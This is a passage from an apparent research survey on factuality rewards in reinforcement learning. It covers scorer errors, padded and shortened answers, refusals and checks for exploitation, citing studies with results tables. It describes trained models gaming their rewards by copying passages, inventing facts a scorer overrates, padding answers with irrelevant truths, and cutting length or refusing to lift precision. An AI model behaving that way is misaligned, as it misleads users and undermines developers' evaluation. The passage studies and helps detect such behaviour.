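Pham and colleagues accept that some applications need verbatim text, and say an ordinary faithfulness reward already produces it. But their model trained with plain GRPO copied heavily and left out most of the expected answers, so a system meant to quote would still need a reward for choosing the right passage. It should also mark its quotations, as GopherCite did. Copying is mainly a problem when the user needs sources combined or explained, or when copied text replaces an answer.

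### When the scorer is wrong

A model that copies sentences from the passages can benefit from correct verdicts, since the passages often do support those sentences. It can also benefit from mistaken verdicts. Kang and colleagues found that reward models make blind guesses too, tending to give an unfamiliar claim the typical score of the unfamiliar examples in their training data.

Developers often train a reward model on another model's answers. Many of the high-scoring answers may be true but unfamiliar to the reward model, which then learns to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general, including false ones.

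A *conservative reward model* avoids this by training on answers sampled from the pretrained model it is built from. That pretrained model is often wrong about things it doesn't know, so most of the unfamiliar examples have low scores, and the reward model learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

A scorer does more harm by overrating false claims than by underrating true ones. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for each true fact and took away 3 for each false one. If a scorer accepts invented facts 70% of the time, inventing one earns 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 points on average, so training encourages the model to invent more. If the scorer rejects true facts instead, the model learns to leave out some useful details.

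They tested this with Llama 2 on biographies and plot summaries:

| Training | True facts, biographies | True facts, plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two models trained with reinforcement learning wrote about the same number of true facts, so the conservative scorer helped mainly by reducing false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the fine-tuned model described a yellow dog owned by a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative scorer wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which was still wrong about the format.

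The conservative reward model may also have benefited from training on answers similar to those it later scored, whereas the standard one was trained on answers from GPT-3.5. The same automatic metric, FActScore, labelled the training data and measured the results. The experiment tested whether closed-book answers were true, not whether a source supported them, but a support checker that too readily accepts some kind of unsupported claim would create the same incentive.

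*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tries to make scorer errors harder to exploit by removing partial credit. A response earns 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and retrieved web documents, and 0 otherwise, so a change of style can't earn a slightly higher score. In the main comparison of long answers from Qwen3-8B, this reward reduced the share of incorrect claims from 76.2% to 45.8%, while a reward with partial credit reduced it to 51.7%. A score for general helpfulness fell by 1.4% with the all-or-nothing reward and by 22.8% with the partial-credit reward.

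The all-or-nothing reward still gives full credit to uninformative answers such as "A song was released", which contradict nothing, but the trained models made nearly the same number of correct claims as before. The KL penalty may have helped, though it hadn't kept answers from getting shorter in the copying experiments. Chen and colleagues also stopped training early if any general test score fell by more than 10%, which may have mattered more.

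### Short answers and padded answers

Rewards based on claim precision give one correct claim the same score as fifty. Developers have therefore added terms for detail, which can create the opposite problem. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, combined three terms to train a model to write long answers without supplied passages:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ

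F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights for detail and relevance. Even the first term favours some detail, because an answer with one supported claim scores 0.50 and an answer with ten scores 0.91.

The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B on six question sets. GPT-4o, a stronger judge than the one used in training, compared the answers with the original model's.

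| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

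Without the relevance term, rewarding detail improved both factual measures but made the answers worse, because the model padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" produced an answer that identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) made padding less useful by specifying which details to reward. They sampled eight answers to each question from the untrained model, extracted the claims, checked them against Wikipedia and kept the important supported ones as a checklist. One part of the reward measures how well an answer covers the checklist and whether the answer contradicts it. Another part uses a trained model to estimate whether each claim is true.

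These results are for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. Recall and precision come from the LongWiki test, and the judge's comparisons come from LongFact. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target of 32, capped at 100%.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 66.1% | 43.5% | |
| Checklist only | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
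| Truthfulness only | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |
| Both | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone nearly halved the number of supported claims. The combined reward avoided this loss and still raised precision. The judge strongly preferred the model trained only on the checklist to the original, even though training had slightly lowered its precision on both tests, so a judge's preference can't replace a check of the facts. The checklist contains only facts the model could already state, so an open-book system would need one drawn from its passages.

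There is reason to be cautious about published gains. In an independent comparison, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 with five methods and tested them all in the same way. None was significantly better overall than the model without this training. These results don't refute the published ones, because the team trained with each method only once and used less compute than the original studies. A reproduction of the three-term reward in its original setup also ran for only a tenth of the original training steps.

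The comparison also shows how brevity can improve a score. FAITH, the method from the previous section that adds a term for the model's knowledge, had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. But its answers averaged 0.4 supported claims, down from 12 for the untrained model.

Refusals had a similar effect for FLAME, a 2024 method that uses fine-tuning and DPO. On SimpleQA, the model trained with FLAME correctly answered 21.5% of the questions it attempted, compared with 18.1% for the model without FLAME training. But it also declined more questions (85.1% compared with 81.2%), and its accuracy over all the questions was slightly lower.

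Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with the three-term reward, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. These claims were about as common in long answers from the other methods, so the reward may not have caused them. The automatic relevance filter removed many claims that people considered relevant, so 36% is an upper estimate.

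### Checking for exploitation

Testing with a checker that wasn't used in training guards against one scorer's mistakes, but it may not reveal copying, because other checkers also favour copied text and its close paraphrases. In Pham and colleagues' tests, a second checker accepted 96.1% of the remaining authored sentences from the model trained with plain GRPO, up from 82.5% before training, so the training would have looked successful by that measure alone.

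Developers also need to compare the trained model's copied share, answer length and refusal rate with the original model's. Pham and colleagues counted it as a shortcut if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rose by more than 3 percentage points, or if length fell below 85% of the original. These limits are somewhat arbitrary, and an application that needs short answers or quotations should set different ones. Checking during training as well as at the end makes sense, because answers from the model trained with plain GRPO had already become shorter within the first quarter of the run.

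Error rates are easier to interpret alongside the number of supported claims in each answer, because a model can lower the rate by writing less. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting claim counts, relevance and abstention rates together. The score given to answers with no claims can also change the result a great deal. FAITH's precision on one set of instructions was 10.1% when such answers counted as zero and 78.1% when the researchers excluded them. For refusals, the developer should check separately whether the passages contained an answer, because declining is a mistake only if they did.

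People should also compare whole answers without knowing which model wrote them. They should see the question and the passages, and be told not to favor an answer merely for being longer or for quoting. A model judge can handle more comparisons, but researchers should test it first. Pham and colleagues tested their judges on pairs of answers with known differences, made only from the untrained models' output. The main judge preferred an intact answer to one with a planted unsupported sentence in 99.3% of pairs, and showed little preference between copied and reworded versions of the same content. The second judge preferred the copied version in 62.9% of pairs, which would bias it against a model trained to use its own words.
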